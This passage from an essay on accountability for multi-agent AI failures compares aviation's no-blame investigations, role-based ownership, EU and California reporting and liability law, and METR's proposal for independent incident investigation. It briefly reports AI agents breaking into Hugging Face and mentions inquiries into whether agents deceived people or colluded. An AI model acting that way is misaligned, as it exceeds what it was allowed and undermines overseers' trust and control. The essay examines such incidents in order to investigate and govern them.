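Aviation separates finding the causes of an accident from deciding whom to punish. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Any court case has to be separate from the investigation. States must also protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses, unless an authority decides that disclosure is worth the damage it may do to future investigations. US law bars the use of the National Transportation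 Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages.

The main reason is that people who fear blame hide information, and Leveson gives the same reason for keeping blame out of CAST. The Annex also defines causes in a way that suits failures without a faulty component. Causes can be actions, omissions, events, conditions or a combination of these, and identifying them does not imply fault.

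Aviation's principle of just culture, as EU law defined it in 2014, protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Software companies have borrowed the idea for reviews of outages. Google asks engineers in its handbook to write these reviews assuming that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, which is close to assuming that each person's action was locally correct. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout similarly stated that its investigation did not assign liability.

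One objection is that a company can use a blameless review to avoid responsibility. It can explain that the system was complex and the failure had no single root cause, and leave customers thinking that nobody has to do anything. The worry has some basis, since the people who write the review usually work for the company that would have to pay.

Defenders of no-blame inquiries can reply that other inquiries can still assign blame. Spain's regulator, for example, opened cases against electricity companies. A no-blame inquiry may also reach further up an organisation than a prosecution does. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, supervision of drivers and lack of protection against complacency, as well as Arizona's oversight of testing.

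These replies work only where someone else is responsible for assigning liability. Aviation has courts, regulators and an investigator independent of the airline. After many software outages there is only the company's own review, so the objection is strong. The answer is probably to add outside scrutiny, because even if engineers faced punishment after a review, their employer would still decide what to publish.

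### Assigning accountability before a failure

If nobody can find a decisive step after a failure, organisations need another basis for accountability. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning it in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system, the person who approves a change, or the person in charge of a safeguard. They also want each agent to have a named owner who oversees its settings and behaviour.

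In the three-agent example, the company needs an owner for each agent and, as the CAST analysis suggested, someone accountable for how the agents affect one another. With only the three owners, each could show that their agent had followed its rule, and the customers would be no better off.

| Role | What the person answers for | Task after the overload |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of each agent | The agent's rule, settings and records | Show what the agent read and did |
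| Owner of the instance list | What an entry means to the programs that read it | Mark instances as "starting" or "serving" |
| Owner of interactions | Approving and testing any rule that changes capacity or traffic | Explain the failure and check that the repairs work together |
| Senior manager | Giving the owners time, information and authority | Answer to customers and fund the repairs |

With these roles in place, the company would know at 2:19 in the morning who had to lead the inquiry, without first deciding which agent had caused the harm. That person would not necessarily be to blame. The owner of interactions probably would be if they had never tested the agents together, but if they had asked for a test and a manager had refused to pay for it, the manager would be to blame instead.

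An owner without the power to act would be another crumple zone. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models tries to guard against this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code applies only to developers' management of systemic risk, but pairing duties with resources would also suit a company with three database agents.

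#### Agents from different organisations

Suppose instead that a cloud provider runs the performance agent, a software company runs the cost agent for its clients, and a delivery network runs the routing agent. No senior manager has authority over all three, so the organisations would have to agree on an owner of interactions.

Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents share an environment agree on common rules in advance. These could require them to test their agents together, report incidents to one another and follow a joint response plan. For the three agents, the agreement should also name who leads an inquiry and who must mark new instances as "starting". Without such an agreement, each organisation could truthfully report that its own agent had worked.

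Common rules can also allow time to catch a mistake. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have let the buyer cancel before the seller shipped anything.

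On the open internet, agents may have no common rules and may not know who they are dealing with. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent could be hostile, and to consider limiting what their own agents can do. A company that lets its agent make large, irreversible commitments to strangers has in effect accepted that it may bear any loss alone.

### The law in December 2026

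#### Reporting incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (European Union, 2024), a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The deadline is shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act includes harm that a system led to "directly or indirectly", and it covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so an incident is not exempt just because the agent followed its rules.

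This duty has little to apply to for now, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Mondaq also reports that draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Under those guidelines, a company could not escape the rules by dividing a sensitive decision among several agents that each look harmless.

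Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, which they can sign to show that they comply, a report should include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* criticised the third draft of the code for not explaining how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use.

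Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to report incidents reaches. OpenAI filed a report after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the EU AI Act required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. An incident that involved only an unreleased model would probably not be covered, because the Act mostly regulates what companies put on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

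#### Compensation in the European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

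A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if it does exactly what its maker specified. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products used with it, including connected ones. Suppose three companies sell the three agents, the database serves home medical alarms, and a patient is injured because a call for help went unanswered. The maker of the cost agent could not win just by showing that the agent followed its rule. The patient could argue that other software often adds instances, and that a safe product would check whether they were working before removing one.

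The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the evidence is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can still rebut the presumption. These rules help when records are incomplete or errors are hard to find, but they help less when the records are complete and the dispute is over whether a product that followed a sensible rule was defective.

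If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. If the patient won €90,000 and all three products were defective, the patient could collect everything from the maker of the routing agent, which would then have to pursue the other two companies. National law governs how they divide the amount. Ferey and Dehez (2016), whom Friedenberg and Halpern cite, found that the Shapley value gives reasonable results when each party's action affects the damage done by the next, and that it matches some earlier court decisions. For the three agents, the two ways of calculating the Shapley value give different shares. If the companies calculated it by switching whole agents on or off, each would owe €30,000. If they calculated it by forcing or withholding the recorded actions, the maker of the performance agent would owe nothing and the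 other two would owe €45,000 each.

The directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. An online shop that lost sales because of the 108,000 unserved requests would have to rely on its contract, and cloud contracts often limit compensation to a credit on the next bill.

#### California

The United States has no comparable federal law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought one was unlikely to pass before the November 2026 election, so state law matters more. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, focusing on catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident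 qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, so developers don't have to include a root-cause analysis.

Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that other parties were at fault, so the problem of many hands remains.

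California and the EU also differ in how much a patient can recover when a company at fault can't pay. In California, companies that share fault are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each generally pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose the patient is awarded $60,000 for medical costs and $30,000 for suffering, a jury assigns each of three companies a third of the fault, and one company is bankrupt. The patient can still recover the full $60,000 but only $20,000 of the $30,000. Under the EU's rule, the patient could recover the whole $90,000 from either of the remaining companies.

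### Reporting a root cause that does not exist

A duty to report a root cause is hard to meet when a failure has none in the usual sense. A developer required to name one may choose whatever is easiest to fix, or whatever lies outside its control. If it names no cause, it may seem to be evading the question, and may actually be doing so.

The reporting duty in the AI Act itself avoids most of this problem because it requires a causal link, not a unique cause. If the three agents were high-risk systems from different providers, all three providers would have to report. The version with two routing agents is harder, because each routing provider could argue that the overload would have happened without its own agent. Under the but-for test, both might avoid having to report, so authorities would do better to apply the NESS test.

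The code of practice fits less well, although its wording allows for several contributing factors. Its main weakness is its focus on the outputs of one model. A developer could explain in detail why its model removed an instance without ever learning that another company's agent had just ordered four. If three developers each filed an accurate analysis of this kind, the authorities would still have to work out how the actions combined.

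The duty should stay, because the analysis forces a company to look beyond the trigger. But instead of a single root cause, the company should have to report the contributing factors, how they interacted, the repair it has chosen, and the name of the person responsible for that repair. Air accident investigators can already list causes, contributing factors or both. A company that truthfully reports "no single root cause" would still have to explain what it will change.

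A fifteen-day deadline may be long enough for companies to report that something happened, but an important contributor can stay hidden for years, as one did in the Flash Crash. Regulators should treat an early explanation as provisional and expect companies to correct it.

### Who should investigate AI incidents?

On 28 July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a proposal for investigating serious incidents involving AI agents. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

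METR's main questions are what the agents did and why. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether any agent deceived people, and whether copies of a model colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour back to training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

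A month later, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI, concentrating on one week of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, nothing redacted was important to their conclusions.

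Critics objected mainly to the investigators' dependence on OpenAI. Legal experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that the only outsiders to examine the incident did so with the company's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, and work with groups such as METR. In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked whether the company had restricted what the investigators could see. Others would start with the states. Fox-Sowell reports in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* that the Aspen Institute has proposed a framework for state investigations.

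Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements under a proposed federal incident database could burden companies without producing much useful information. Reporting could also expose them to lawsuits, he said. He would focus on critical incidents.

In aviation, investigators can demand evidence, and in return the law restricts how others may use some of it in court. A similar rule for AI would address part of Thierer's concern about lawsuits, but it could also leave injured people without the facts they need. Lawmakers would therefore have to protect the investigators' conclusions and witness statements while leaving the underlying logs open to a court order, as the EU's disclosure rules allow.

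METR's proposal addresses agents that act against their users' intentions, so it focuses heavily on training. An investigator of the three-agent example would have little use for training data, even if language models ran the agents. They would need each agent's instructions, a record of what it had read and when, and a way to run all three together. If three organisations owned the agents, permission from one would give the investigator evidence about only that organisation's agent. An investigator with legal powers could require all three organisations to provide evidence, at least if they were all in the same country.
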